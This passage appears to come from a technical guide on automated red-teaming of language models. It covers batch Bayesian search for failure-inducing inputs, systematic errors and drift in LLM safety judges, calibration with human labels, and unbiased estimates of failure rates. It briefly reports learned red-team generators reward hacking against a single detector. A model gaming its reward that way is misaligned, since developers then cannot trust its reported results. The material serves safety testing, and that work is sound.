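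In a one-dimensional example with 500 tests, the adaptive version of the method was among the most accurate, while using only 60 distinct inputs and testing some up to 30 times. On a simulated epidemic, looking four steps ahead was about as accurate as a version with almost no repeats, but reduced computing time from 812 seconds to 271. In another set of simulations, choosing tests one at a time helped much less when the surrogate assumed the same noise at every input.

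These results concern prediction accuracy across the whole input space. A safety team has little reason to measure harmless inputs precisely, so it would want to concentrate its repeats on inputs that probably cause failures.

### One run each or five runs each

The team can use its 100 parallel slots to test 100 inputs once or 20 inputs five times. The better split for finding the single worst input depends on how noisy one run is. Suppose the candidates' true means are uncorrelated and normally distributed around 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the noise is also normal. After the batch, the team picks the input with the highest predicted mean. The table shows the average true mean of the input picked.

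| Standard deviation of noise in one run | 100 inputs once | 20 inputs five times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

The two options are equally good when the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.22. A pass-or-fail run is that noisy when the input fails about 5% of the time.

For finding as many failing inputs as possible, the important factor is how much better the top 20 candidates are than the rest. The next table shows how many inputs fail at least once.

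| Failure probabilities | 100 inputs once | 20 inputs five times |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for every input | 1.0 | 0.98 |
| 10% for every input | 10.0 | 8.2 |
| 30% for the top 20, 5% for the rest | 10.0 | 16.6 |

When all candidates are equally promising, testing each one once is always at least as good as testing fewer of them five times each, because a second failure on the same input adds nothing to the count of failing inputs. When failures are very rare, the choice hardly matters. Five runs each are much better when the surrogate has found a small group of inputs that are far more likely to fail than the others. The team can also test widely during the search and leave most repeats until afterwards, to confirm what it found.

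Repeating an input is more worthwhile when its first run requires costly preparation that later runs can share. *Adaptive Replication Strategies in Trust-Region-Based Bayesian Optimization of Stochastic Functions* (Binois and Larson, 2025) gives an example with at most ten runs available. The best number of runs was two when preparation cost as much as one run, six when it cost ten times as much, and ten when it cost a thousand times as much. An agent test that needs a complicated simulated office may have similar costs, provided the software can copy the prepared environment for each run.

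Binois and Larson also note that most batch rules ignore the possibility of repeats. Their rule calculates q-EI for a few important inputs and estimates how much a planned set of tests, including repeats, would reduce it. They set the number of runs in advance by requiring the tests to reduce the variance of the prediction by a chosen fraction, such as 20%. From the formula for the updated variance, a 20% reduction takes $r^2/(4\sigma^2)$ runs, rounded up. An input that fails half the time needs seven runs if the standard deviation of its predicted mean is 0.1, but only one if it is 0.3, because a single result then removes more than 20% of the variance.

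### Adaptive repeats within a batch

*Batch Bayesian Optimization for Replicable Experimental Design* (Dai, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) combines batch Thompson sampling with a rule that gives noisier inputs more runs.

1. It picks an input by Thompson sampling.
2. It gives that input $n=\lceil r^2(x)/R^2\rceil$ runs, where the brackets mean rounding up and $R^2$ is the largest noise variance allowed in an average.
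3. It repeats these two steps until it has filled all the slots.
4. It runs everything in parallel, averages the results for each input and updates the surrogate.

If the last input needs more runs than there are slots left, the software finishes its runs in the next round.

Dai and colleagues choose $R^2$ by minimising their theoretical upper bound on the search's losses. With $B$ slots, $R^2$ is then the highest noise variance of any input, divided by $\sqrt{B}-1$, so with 100 slots it is a ninth of that variance. In their experiments they multiplied this value by 0.2 or 0.3, which leads to more repeats. The table applies the rule to pass-or-fail scores, whose highest possible noise variance is 0.25.

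| Failure probability | Noise variance of one run | Runs, theoretical setting | Runs, with $R^2$ multiplied by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 9 | 30 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 4 | 11 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 1 | 2 |

With the theoretical setting, a batch of 100 could therefore contain 11 inputs that fail half the time, but with the setting used in the experiments it could contain only three. The rule gives very few runs to inputs that rarely fail. One or two runs are enough to show that such an input has a low mean, but not to distinguish a failure probability of 1% from zero.

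The noise variance is usually unknown, so a second version of the method predicts it with another Gaussian process and uses a cautious upper estimate to set the number of runs. This version needs at least two runs per input, and an experiment on plant growth used at least five. With 100 slots, a minimum of five runs limits each batch to 20 inputs.

Dai and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the best input in each batch approaches the true optimum. The proof assumes that the noise is normally distributed and that the mean score varies smoothly across the inputs. If the noise variance is unknown, it must vary smoothly too. Pass-or-fail scores don't quite meet the normality assumption, because rare failures produce large errors more often than a normal distribution with the same variance would.

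In a simulated problem with 50 slots, Thompson sampling without repeats did far worse than the adaptive method. With five runs per input, it improved quickly at first but ended with poor results, while with 20 it started slowly and ended better. The adaptive method consistently beat every fixed number of runs. It also did well at tuning a machine-learning classifier and at choosing growing conditions for plants in simulations based on real laboratory data. The main comparisons were with Thompson sampling at fixed numbers of runs, so they support adapting the number of repeats but do not show whether the method would beat noisy EI.

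### Rules designed for pass-or-fail results

A rule can also work directly with the chance of a pass or a failure. Letham, Guan and colleagues (2022) did this in *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation* for experiments on human perception, where a person either notices a difference or doesn't. Their surrogate resembles the probit model described earlier. They derived exact formulas for how a positive or negative answer at one input would change the probability that any other input lies above a threshold. In their benchmarks, rules that considered a test's effect on the whole space did better than rules that considered only the tested point.

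A safety team might set the threshold at a failure probability of 10%, and the method would map which inputs lie above it. Like other level-set methods, it is a poor way to collect failures on a small budget.

*Mixed Likelihood Variational Gaussian Processes* (2025) extends this kind of surrogate to learn from more than one type of response. A similar model could combine pass-or-fail verdicts with graded scores, which would keep the information in near misses without treating every score as normally distributed. Neither paper proposes a batch version of EI for pass-or-fail scores, and there seems to be no widely used one.

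### What theory proves about convergence

In *On the Convergence Rate of Noisy Bayesian Optimization with Expected Improvement*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved the first convergence results for standard EI with noisy scores when the true function is a random draw from the surrogate's own Gaussian process. With a squared-exponential kernel, which assumes very smooth functions, their upper bound on the gap between the best observed score and the true maximum shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of tests, ignoring logarithmic factors.

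This guarantee is weak because a lucky score can close the gap. With a pass-or-fail judge, one chance failure is enough, even if the input almost never fails again.

*Bayesian Optimization with Expected Improvement* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by largely the same group, gives a stronger result for incumbents based on predicted means. If the incumbent is the highest predicted mean, over either the tested inputs or the whole space, the average gap between the true maximum and the true scores of the tested inputs falls towards zero as the search goes on. This holds for both squared-exponential and Matérn kernels.

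With the best observed score as the incumbent, the paper proves only that either the average shortfall falls to zero or the best observed score quickly reaches the true maximum. The argument for the first outcome fails once noise pushes an observed score above the true maximum. The paper recommends using the highest predicted mean among the tested inputs as the incumbent, mainly because searching a continuous space for the highest predicted mean takes too long. That reason doesn't apply to a fixed pool, where the software predicts every input's score anyway, and using the highest predicted mean over the whole pool has a slightly better guarantee.

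The proofs assume normal errors with the same variance everywhere, a function that cannot change faster than a fixed rate, and one test at a time. Their bounds are also of little use at realistic budgets. For the squared-exponential kernel, halving the bound on the average shortfall takes about 16 times as many tests, even without the logarithmic factors. Those factors grow with the number of dimensions, and for a 768-dimensional embedding they make the bound meaningless at 2,000 tests.

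In their proof for corrected EI, Zhou and colleagues allow the noise variance to differ between inputs, but they assume that the search stops once the rule's value falls below a chosen threshold. They also assume that the uncertainty at the true maximum shrinks about as fast as it does at the tested inputs. Wang and colleagues criticise an earlier proof for relying on this second assumption without proving it. The assumption can fail if the search never tests an input similar to the true maximum, because the uncertainty there stays high.

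## Errors made by the judge

Acquisition rules for noisy scores assume that errors average out over repeated tests. Some of a judge's errors do, but others recur whenever the judge grades the same kind of output, and a search can wrongly count them as failures of the target model.

### Random and systematic error

A judge that is a language model can give the same output different verdicts. Suppose it calls one safe output harmful on 30% of readings. If the team collects five verdicts and takes the majority, the chance of a false alarm falls to 16%, and with more verdicts it approaches zero. Removing this random error takes only extra grading, since the target model does not have to run again.

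Suppose the judge calls a safe output harmful on 80% of readings. The majority of five verdicts is then wrong 94% of the time, so repeating the judgement makes the error more likely. This error is systematic, because the judge's average verdict on that output is wrong. Running the judge at temperature zero removes most of the random error but none of the systematic error.

A noise term in the surrogate accounts for only the random part of the judge's error, so the surrogate fits any systematic error as if it were a real property of the input.

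### How many judged failures are real

Two rates describe a pass-or-fail judge. The detection rate $d$ is the share of true failures that it marks as failures, and the false-alarm rate $a$ is the share of safe outputs that it marks as failures. If a share $\theta$ of all outputs are true failures, the judged failure rate is

$$p=\theta\,d+(1-\theta)\,a$$

The first term counts real failures and the second counts false alarms, so the share of judged failures that are real is $\theta d/p$.

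Suppose 1% of outputs are true failures, and the judge detects 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other outputs. Its verdict is correct for 95% of outputs, but only 15% of the outputs it flags are true failures, because it flags 0.9% of all outputs correctly and 4.95% wrongly. If only 0.1% of outputs were true failures, the share of flagged outputs that are true failures would fall to 2%.

A search changes these figures, for better or worse. The table assumes 2,000 evaluations and a detection rate of 90% throughout.

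| Outputs tested | True failure rate | False-alarm rate | Judged failures | Real ones among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 1% | 5% | 117 | 18 (15%) |
| Search that found real failures | 30% | 5% | 610 | 540 (89%) |
| Search that drifted to the judge's errors | 5% | 40% | 850 | 90 (11%) |

A successful search makes the judge's verdicts more trustworthy, because it tests inputs where real failures are common. The drifted search has the most judged failures of the three but only a sixth as many real failures as the successful search, and one could not detect this difference from the judge's scores.

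### Why a search can drift

If $p(x)$ is the failure probability of input $x$, and the judge's two rates also depend on the input, the average verdict that the surrogate learns is

$$p(x)\,d(x)+(1-p(x))\,a(x)$$

Any rule that favours high scores will favour inputs with a high false-alarm rate as much as inputs with a high failure probability. A group of inputs that never cause failures but have a false-alarm rate of 30.5% looks exactly as promising as the successful search's inputs in the table. The judge tends to make the same mistake on similar outputs, so one false alarm raises the predicted scores of similar inputs, and the search tests those next.

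As the target model becomes safer, the search is more likely to drift towards inputs that the judge wrongly marks as failures. If developers fix the failures found by the successful search, the judged failure rate for those inputs falls from 30.5% to about 5%. The inputs with a false-alarm rate of 40% keep their high scores, so the next search is more likely to concentrate on them.

If the judge misses a certain kind of harm, inputs that cause it get low scores and the search moves away from them. Checking only the outputs that the judge marked as failures will never reveal this problem, so the team also has to check some of the outputs that the judge passed.

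### How much the error rates vary

Drift requires the judge's error rate to differ between kinds of output, and there is good evidence that it does. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested four open safety judges on 50 harmful and 50 safe outputs. They had a language model rewrite each output in a different style without changing its meaning. A person who labelled the new versions agreed with the original labels in at least 99% of cases. The table shows the effect of rewriting the outputs as stories.

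| Judge | Missed failures, original | Missed failures, story | False alarms, original | False alarms, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

The HarmBench classifier missed 18 of the 50 harmful outputs instead of 6. The sample is small, but an increase of 24 percentage points is hard to attribute to chance. Bullet points, by contrast, changed no judge's share of missed failures by more than two percentage points. All the judges ran at temperature zero, so these errors are systematic.

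*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is a larger study of outputs from adversarial tests. It covers 100 harmful requests, four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and five ways of eliciting harmful answers. The StrongREJECT judge first screened the outputs, and people then labelled 6,642 of those it flagged as harmful. The researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of four other judges.

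On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, the four judges were right little more than half the time. For requests with no adversarial changes, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of outputs from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Changing the threshold would not have helped much. For a judge called JailJudge, the chance that a random harmful output from Llama scored higher than a random harmless one was between 0.48 and 0.64, compared with 0.5 for guessing, depending on how the researchers had elicited the outputs.

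These figures apply to the results of a search, which one judge has also already flagged, but not to outputs in general, because the screening removed the plain refusals that almost any judge would get right. The study is less clear about how often StrongREJECT was right. Its counts imply that 22% of the flagged outputs were really harmful, but the percentages printed beside them imply 78%. The lower figure seems more likely, because the paper also describes the number of outputs as falling from the least harmful rating to the most harmful.

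Beyer and colleagues compared StrongREJECT with the HarmBench classifier on 5,269,564 outputs from ten attack methods and 25 target models. StrongREJECT has a stricter definition of harm and reported fewer failures throughout. The gap varied, reaching 25 percentage points for some methods and 24 for some models, so the choice of judge can distort comparisons between them. The outputs had no human labels, so the comparison cannot show which judge was more accurate.

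Human labels were available in another case. An automated judge had rated OpenAI's o1 as safe on about 87.5% of 313 harmful requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 78.9%, a significant difference ($p\approx0.004$). The judge had underrated the safety of both models, but Claude's by much more. With human labels, the figures were 92% and 90%, and the difference was no longer significant ($p\approx0.38$).

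### Current judges

Newer judges still disagree with one another. In *MultiBreak* (2026), the failure rates measured by Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard, both released in 2025, differed by about 30% on two of the target models. *ShallowDefend* (2026) reports only moderate correlations between judges' verdicts on individual outputs. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that language models are better at recognising explicit harm such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

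Other recent results are much more favourable. In *RedDarwin* (2026), two people independently labelled 100 outputs and agreed with a DeepSeek V4 Flash judge on 95% and 96% of them. The judge counted 47 failures and the two people counted 42 and 45, which implies a false-alarm rate of between 5% and 9%. That is good enough when nearly half the outputs are failures. If only 1% were failures and the judge's error rates stayed the same, only 10% to 15% of the failures it counted would be real.

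Zhang and colleagues had six language models review 282 verdicts from one of their CART searches, and the reviewers agreed with 98.9% of them. This shows that the verdicts were consistent, but the reviewers could share the original judge's mistakes.

People also disagree about what counts as harmful. In a check of 100 outputs for *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), the human labellers agreed with one another 83% of the time and with GPT-4 81% of the time, so no judge can be expected to match every person's labels on a task like this. Beyer and colleagues also present the case for automated judges, which is that researchers keep making the definitions of harm more precise and that no other method is practical at this scale.

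### Whether searches drift in practice

The first version of Rainbow Teaming, a quality-diversity search, scored inputs by the probability that a classifier assigned to the target model's reply being unsafe. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the developers, reports in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) that the search found inputs that made the model fail, but also inputs whose safe replies the classifier rated as unsafe. The search then favoured these misjudged inputs, and they filled its archive.

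The paper on the method includes an experiment on this problem that compared two versions of the search, with Llama 2-chat 7B as the target. One version kept whichever input Llama Guard scored higher. The other used a judge that read two replies and picked the more harmful one. The first version found more failures according to Llama Guard but fewer according to GPT-4, which had not guided either search. The two versions used different models to guide the search and also differed in whether the model scored replies or compared them, so the experiment cannot show which change helped. It also relied on GPT-4 rather than people to decide which failures were real.

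Learned generators can also engage in reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing what their developers intended. Early experiments in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) rewarded a generator with the output of a single automatic detector, which led to more reward hacking. The researchers found no significant examples when they trained on many different goals, each with its own grading instructions for a judge.

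*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that human ratings of harm stayed roughly flat while the methods optimised their inputs. This is weaker evidence of drift than it seems, because people rated only outputs that StrongREJECT had flagged. If optimisation turned refusals into harmful answers, the number of real failures would rise, but the average rating of the flagged outputs might not.

Drift towards the judge's mistakes is a real risk when a search optimises a judge's score, but it is not inevitable. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) reports that optimising against an imperfect judge increased real failures, even after a correction based on human labels. In the Bayesian red-teaming experiments described earlier, people confirmed 58% of the failures that the judge flagged in the search's results, a larger share than for either text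 generator. How far a search drifts probably depends on how common real failures are compared with the judge's mistakes, but no study appears to have measured this for batch expected improvement (q-EI).

### Using several judges

If judges made independent errors, combining their verdicts would greatly reduce those errors. Suppose three judges each detect 90% of failures and raise false alarms on 5% of safe outputs. A majority vote would detect 97% of failures and raise false alarms on only 0.7% of safe outputs. If 1% of outputs were true failures, the share of judged failures that are real would rise from 15% with one judge to 58% with the vote.

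Judges make many of the same errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* measured how often each of its four judges was right on outputs that the other three got wrong. Judges that were right on 51% to 59% of all outputs were right on only 17% to 30% of these. If the judges' errors were independent, their accuracy would have stayed the same. The average of the judges' scores did not clearly match human ratings, and on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong.

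Disagreement between judges is still a useful sign that a person should check an output, but agreement is weak evidence that the verdict is right. The researchers also tried keeping only the 41 requests that were easiest to judge, which raised average accuracy to 70%. But a safety team that did this would no longer be searching for the kinds of harm that are hardest to recognise.

### Calibration on human labels

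If the team knows the judge's two error rates, it can solve the earlier formula for the true failure rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in a form for failure rates:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p-\hat a}{\hat d-\hat a}$$

The hats mark estimates. The team estimates $d$ and $a$ by comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels on a sample of outputs. In the first example, the judged rate of 5.85% gives $(0.0585-0.05)/(0.90-0.05)=1\%$, which is the true rate.

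When failures are rare, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the assumed false-alarm rate. If the true false-alarm rate were 6% instead of the assumed 5%, the judged rate would be 6.84% and the corrected estimate 2.2%, more than double the true failure rate. If the false-alarm rate were 4%, the corrected estimate would be negative.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the variance of the corrected estimate. With $n$ judged outputs, and human labels for $m_0$ safe outputs and $m_1$ failures, it is approximately

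$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\theta)^2\dfrac{a(1-a)}{m_0}+\theta^2\dfrac{d(1-d)}{m_1}}{(d-a)^2}$$

The first term shrinks as the judge grades more outputs, but the other two depend on the number of human labels. When $\theta$ is 1%, almost all the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate. Even if the judge grades unlimited outputs, human labels for 500 safe outputs leave a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, slightly larger than the rate being estimated. If the team ignored the judge and had people label 500 random outputs, the standard error would be 0.4 points.

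The judge is most useful for estimating an average when about half the outputs are failures. Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, and estimating directly from the labels was still more precise than using them to correct any of the judges. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, the corrected judge was more precise than the labels alone.

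Lee, Zeng and colleagues also show that the correction stays valid when the true failure rate changes, as long as the judge's two error rates do not. It therefore works for a search that finds real failures, but not for one that drifts towards inputs the judge wrongly marks as failures. For the successful search in the earlier table, it corrects the judged rate of 30.5% to the true rate of 30%. For the drifted search, a team that still assumed a false-alarm rate of 5% would correct the judged rate of 42.5% to 44%, when the true rate is 5%.

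Error rates can also change with the target model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured $d-a$ for judges that marked exam answers as correct or incorrect. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the difference was 0.18 on biology answers from Gemma 3 and 0.53 on those from Qwen 2.5. In one comparison, using the same calibration for both models gave a confident result in the wrong direction. In simulations, the correction could make the judge's figures worse. Old labels are therefore a poor basis for comparing a new model with its predecessor.

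A safer approach is to have people label a random sample of the search's own outputs. The team averages the human label minus the judge's verdict over that sample, then adds this average to the judged rate for the whole set. In the drifted search, the average would be about −37.5 points, which brings 42.5% down to 5%. This is the basic form of prediction-powered inference, and it does not assume that error rates carry over from earlier data. But if the search continues to drift, the team needs new labels.

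Beyer and colleagues advise researchers to check about 100 outputs by hand for each new attack or defence. If the team draws those 100 at random from the outputs the judge marked as failures, its estimate of the share that are real will have a margin of error of at most about ten percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a search where 89% of the marked failures are real from one where 11% are.

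Human labels can also help the team improve the judge's instructions, but the gains may not carry over to other cases. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge agreed with people on 80% of the 15 cases used for tuning but only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

### Human labels in the surrogate

Calibration corrects the count after a search, whereas adding human labels to the surrogate can redirect the search while it is running. Engineers use a similar method to combine a rough simulation with an accurate but expensive one. The surrogate splits the judge's average score for an input into two unknown functions:

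$$J(x)=H(x)+\delta(x)$$

Here $H(x)$ is the score that people would give and $\delta(x)$ is the judge's systematic error. Each has its own Gaussian process. Every evaluation gives information about $H(x) + \delta(x)$, and a human label gives information about $H(x)$ alone. The search then uses the acquisition function to find high values of $H$ instead of $J$.

Suppose $H$ and $\delta$ are independent, with starting means of 0.1 and 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2 each. Inputs A and B are similar, with a correlation of 0.8 in both functions, and the judge gives both a score of 0.9. The surrogate cannot yet separate harm from judge error, so it predicts a true score of 0.5 for each. A person then reads A's output and labels it harmless, a true score of 0. The surrogate now attributes all of A's score to judge error, and its prediction for B falls from 0.5 to 0.1. This one label therefore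 makes the search less likely to choose B and other inputs similar to A.

This method works only if the judge's errors vary gradually across the embedding space. A human label on one topic is little help in predicting false alarms on an unrelated topic. The judge's mistakes may also depend on the style of the output, but the embedding describes the input. Human labels contain errors too, so they need their own noise term. The method has a sound basis in engineering, but no published work appears to have tested it in a search for language-model failures.

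### A separate judge for confirmation

The team can use one judge to steer the search and another to check the results. The search selects for the first judge's errors, which biases that judge's verdicts on the final list. A second judge that had no part in the search avoids this bias, except where it makes the same mistakes as the first. In the Rainbow Teaming experiment, the difference between Llama Guard's and GPT-4's verdicts showed that something had gone wrong.

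How much a second judge helps depends on how well it separates the first judge's false alarms from real failures. Suppose 15% of the failures flagged by the first judge are real. If the second judge confirms 90% of the real ones and 5% of the false alarms, 76% of those it confirms are real. If it confirms 60% of the real ones and 50% of the false alarms, only 17% are. The judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which had this same task, were closer to the second case. They were older open models, and a stronger judge might do much better, but the team would need human labels to find out.

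Collecting more outputs from the same input cannot replace a second judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends gathering several judged failures for each request before concluding that the model has failed on it. If each judged failure has an independent 15% chance of being real, 14 of them give about a 90% chance that at least one is. But if the judge misreads a certain kind of answer and the input keeps producing that kind, all 14 may be false alarms for the same reason.

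The second judge's verdicts also must not influence the search. If the team keeps adjusting the search until the second judge confirms more of the results, it is optimising against that judge too, and needs a new one for the final check.

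## Dividing the budget and confirming what was found

The basic loop uses 100 of the team's 2,000 evaluations for a random first round and the other 1,900 for the search. This leaves none for checking whether the failures recur, and 100 random runs are too few to estimate precisely how often the model fails overall. A better plan reserves part of the budget for each of these tasks.

### A plan for 2,000 evaluations

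| Stage | Evaluations | Rounds of 100 | Outputs that people read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample from the pool | 300 | 3 | 300 |
| Search | 1,100 | 11 | 100 |
| Fresh runs of 30 selected inputs | 600 | 6 | up to 200 |

No published study appears to have tested how to split such a budget, so these shares are a judgement.

The random sample provides the surrogate's starting data and an estimate of the whole pool's failure rate. If people read all 300 outputs, the estimate doesn't depend on the judge, whose false alarms could easily outnumber the real failures.

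The search gets the largest share of the budget because it finds most of the failures. People read a random sample of 100 of its judged failures to estimate how many are real.

Before the last stage, the team groups similar failures and picks one input from each group. A person reads the output that led to each choice, so that the team doesn't use fresh runs on false alarms. After the fresh runs, people read the outputs that were judged to be failures. Reading 600 outputs at two minutes each takes 20 hours, though long agent transcripts take far longer.

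The shares should change with the problem:

- **Noisier outputs.** If most of the failing inputs fail only about 5% of the time, 20 fresh runs are too few. The team could run 25 inputs 40 times each and cut the search to 700 evaluations. If outputs barely vary, five runs per input are enough, which frees 450 evaluations for the search.
- **Rarer failures.** If 0.1% of the pool fails, 300 random runs have only a 26% chance of including a failure. Doubling the sample raises that to 45%, so extra evaluations are better spent on a search guided by graded scores.
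- **Fewer rounds.** With four rounds of 500, the team could use one for the random sample, two for the search and one for fresh runs. The larger starting sample helps because the surrogate has only two chances to choose.

### Why only fresh runs count

An input reaches the shortlist because it scored highly, and part of that score may be luck. Suppose the team tests 1,000 inputs once each, and the model fails on each input 1% of the time. About ten inputs will produce a failure. Running each of those ten another 20 times would produce about two failures in 200 runs, which matches the true rate of 1%. Including the ten original runs would raise the estimate to 12 failures in 210, or 5.7%. The team should leave every run from the search out of the estimate.

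This bias is called the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured it in systems where language models rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score on that set was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 unused questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Measuring the gain on 64 unused questions removed the bias on average, but noise still left a single estimate off by about 6 points, so each estimate from fresh data also needs an uncertainty interval.

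The team should fix the shortlist before the first fresh run, as Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, because picking a winner from the fresh results would bring back the selection bias. If all 30 inputs truly fail 30% of the time, the highest measured rate will be about 52% on average. To name the single worst input, the team can use half of each input's runs to choose it and the other half to measure its failure rate.

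A control can show whether the search found anything that repeated tries would not have. *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes a search that altered mathematics questions until a model got them wrong. The researchers reran each failing version five times, and the failure rate stayed high. As a control, they ran the original questions as many times as the search had, which produced fewer failures.

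### Reporting a failure probability

A failure that does not recur may still be real. An input that makes the model fail 10% of the time has a 35% chance of producing no failures in ten fresh runs. One output that a person has confirmed as harmful proves that the model can produce it, and the fresh runs only estimate how often. An input with no failures in its fresh runs should therefore stay in the report, along with the results of those runs.

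The table shows three ways to spend 600 fresh runs.

| Inputs and runs | Chance that an input with a 10% failure probability fails again | 95% interval after no failures | 95% interval if half the runs fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 inputs, 10 runs each | 65% | 0–28% | 24–76% |
| 30 inputs, 20 runs each | 88% | 0–16% | 30–70% |
| 10 inputs, 60 runs each | 99.8% | 0–6% | 38–62% |

A simple rule is to report the number of failures, the number of fresh runs and the 95% Wilson interval. If a share $\hat p$ of $n$ runs fail, and $z=1.96$, the interval is

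$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Two failures in 20 runs give a 95% Wilson interval of 3% to 30% for the failure rate. The more familiar normal approximation gives −3% to 23%, and its interval has zero width when there are no failures. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small evaluations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*. Even with 100 results, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval based on the beta distribution, which also gives 3% to 30% here.

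The team must fix the number of runs in advance. If it stopped at the first failure and divided one by the number of runs, an input with a failure probability of 10% would get an estimate of 26% on average.

Twenty runs are too few to estimate the failure rate of an input that makes the model fail once in 10,000 runs. Angell and colleagues can estimate probabilities that small with about 500 samples. They draw answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the target and reweight them by how likely the original model is to produce them. This requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack.

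### The search's success rate is not the model's failure rate

In the running example, 100 of the 100,000 inputs cause failures. Suppose the search finds 55 of them in its 1,100 evaluations. Its success rate is then 5%, fifty times the pool's failure rate of 0.1%. A better search would have a higher success rate on the same model.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues write in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) that concentrating tests on failures "forfeits the probabilistic interpretation" of the results. A failure rate is meaningful only for a stated distribution of inputs. Here that distribution is uniform over the pool, which may contain a far higher proportion of risky requests than ordinary use does.

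Success rates also depend on how many answers researchers sample per request. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison of two methods with success rates of 89% and 31%. The first method succeeded if any of 392 sampled answers was harmful, while the second had only one answer per request. In the paper's own test, giving Llama 2 7B each plain request 50 times at a high temperature produced at least one harmful answer for 83% of requests. The best of 17 specialised methods in an earlier study reached 88%, though that study used a different judge.

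The simplest way to estimate the pool's failure rate is to test a random sample. If none of $n$ random runs fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate, $p$, solves $(1-p)^n=0.05$, which gives roughly $p=3/n$. For 300 runs without a failure, the bound is about 1%. Each run should use a different input. If 1% of inputs always fail, the chance of seeing no failures is 5% when 300 inputs are tested once each, but 74% when 30 inputs are tested ten times each.

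**Active testing** chooses inputs at random but favours those likely to be informative, then corrects for the uneven choice. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, use the estimate

$$\hat R=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}v_m\,y_m,\qquad v_m=c_m\,\frac{u_m}{q_m}+(1-c_m)$$

Here $N$ is the size of the pool, $M$ is the number of tests, and $y_m$ is 1 if test $m$ fails and 0 otherwise. The software chose the input for test $m$ from those remaining with probability $q_m$, and a uniform draw would have chosen it with probability $u_m$. The factor $c_m=(N-M)/(N-m)$ is close to 1 when the pool is much larger than the number of tests. If every remaining input was equally likely to be chosen, the weight $v_m$ is 1. If the input was 50 times as likely to be chosen as under a uniform draw, its weight is about 1/50.

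Suppose the 1,000 inputs selected using the surrogate include all 100 failures, and the team draws half of its 200 tests from them. The team finds about ten failures, each with a weight of 1/50, so the estimate is $10/50/200=0.1\%$. The standard error is about 0.03 percentage points, compared with 0.22 for 200 uniform draws. But if the selection misses a failure and the team draws it, that one result has a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate by a percentage point.

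The correction requires a known, positive selection probability for every input. Expected improvement (EI) takes the top-ranked inputs, so all others have a probability of zero and no weighting can correct the estimate. In *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) choose a small share of inputs uniformly at random, which guarantees every input a positive probability. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) also aims for an unbiased estimate, with only 100 labelled inputs.

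The evidence for active testing is mixed. Berrada and colleagues found that it reduced estimation error by a median of 32% compared with random sampling across four text-classification tasks. When they estimated the error from a single run, their approximate 95% intervals contained the true error 88% of the time. Huang and colleagues tested two versions that used these weights on nine datasets, using 1% of each, and each version beat random sampling on only three. The method needs a reasonably good surrogate, which the team does not have at the start.

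**A surrogate-based estimate** averages the surrogate's predictions over the whole pool, as ProEval does. It can use every result from the search, however the team chose the inputs. But the surrogate's errors bias the estimate, and Ashouritaklimi and colleagues warn that this bias matters more as a larger budget reduces random error.

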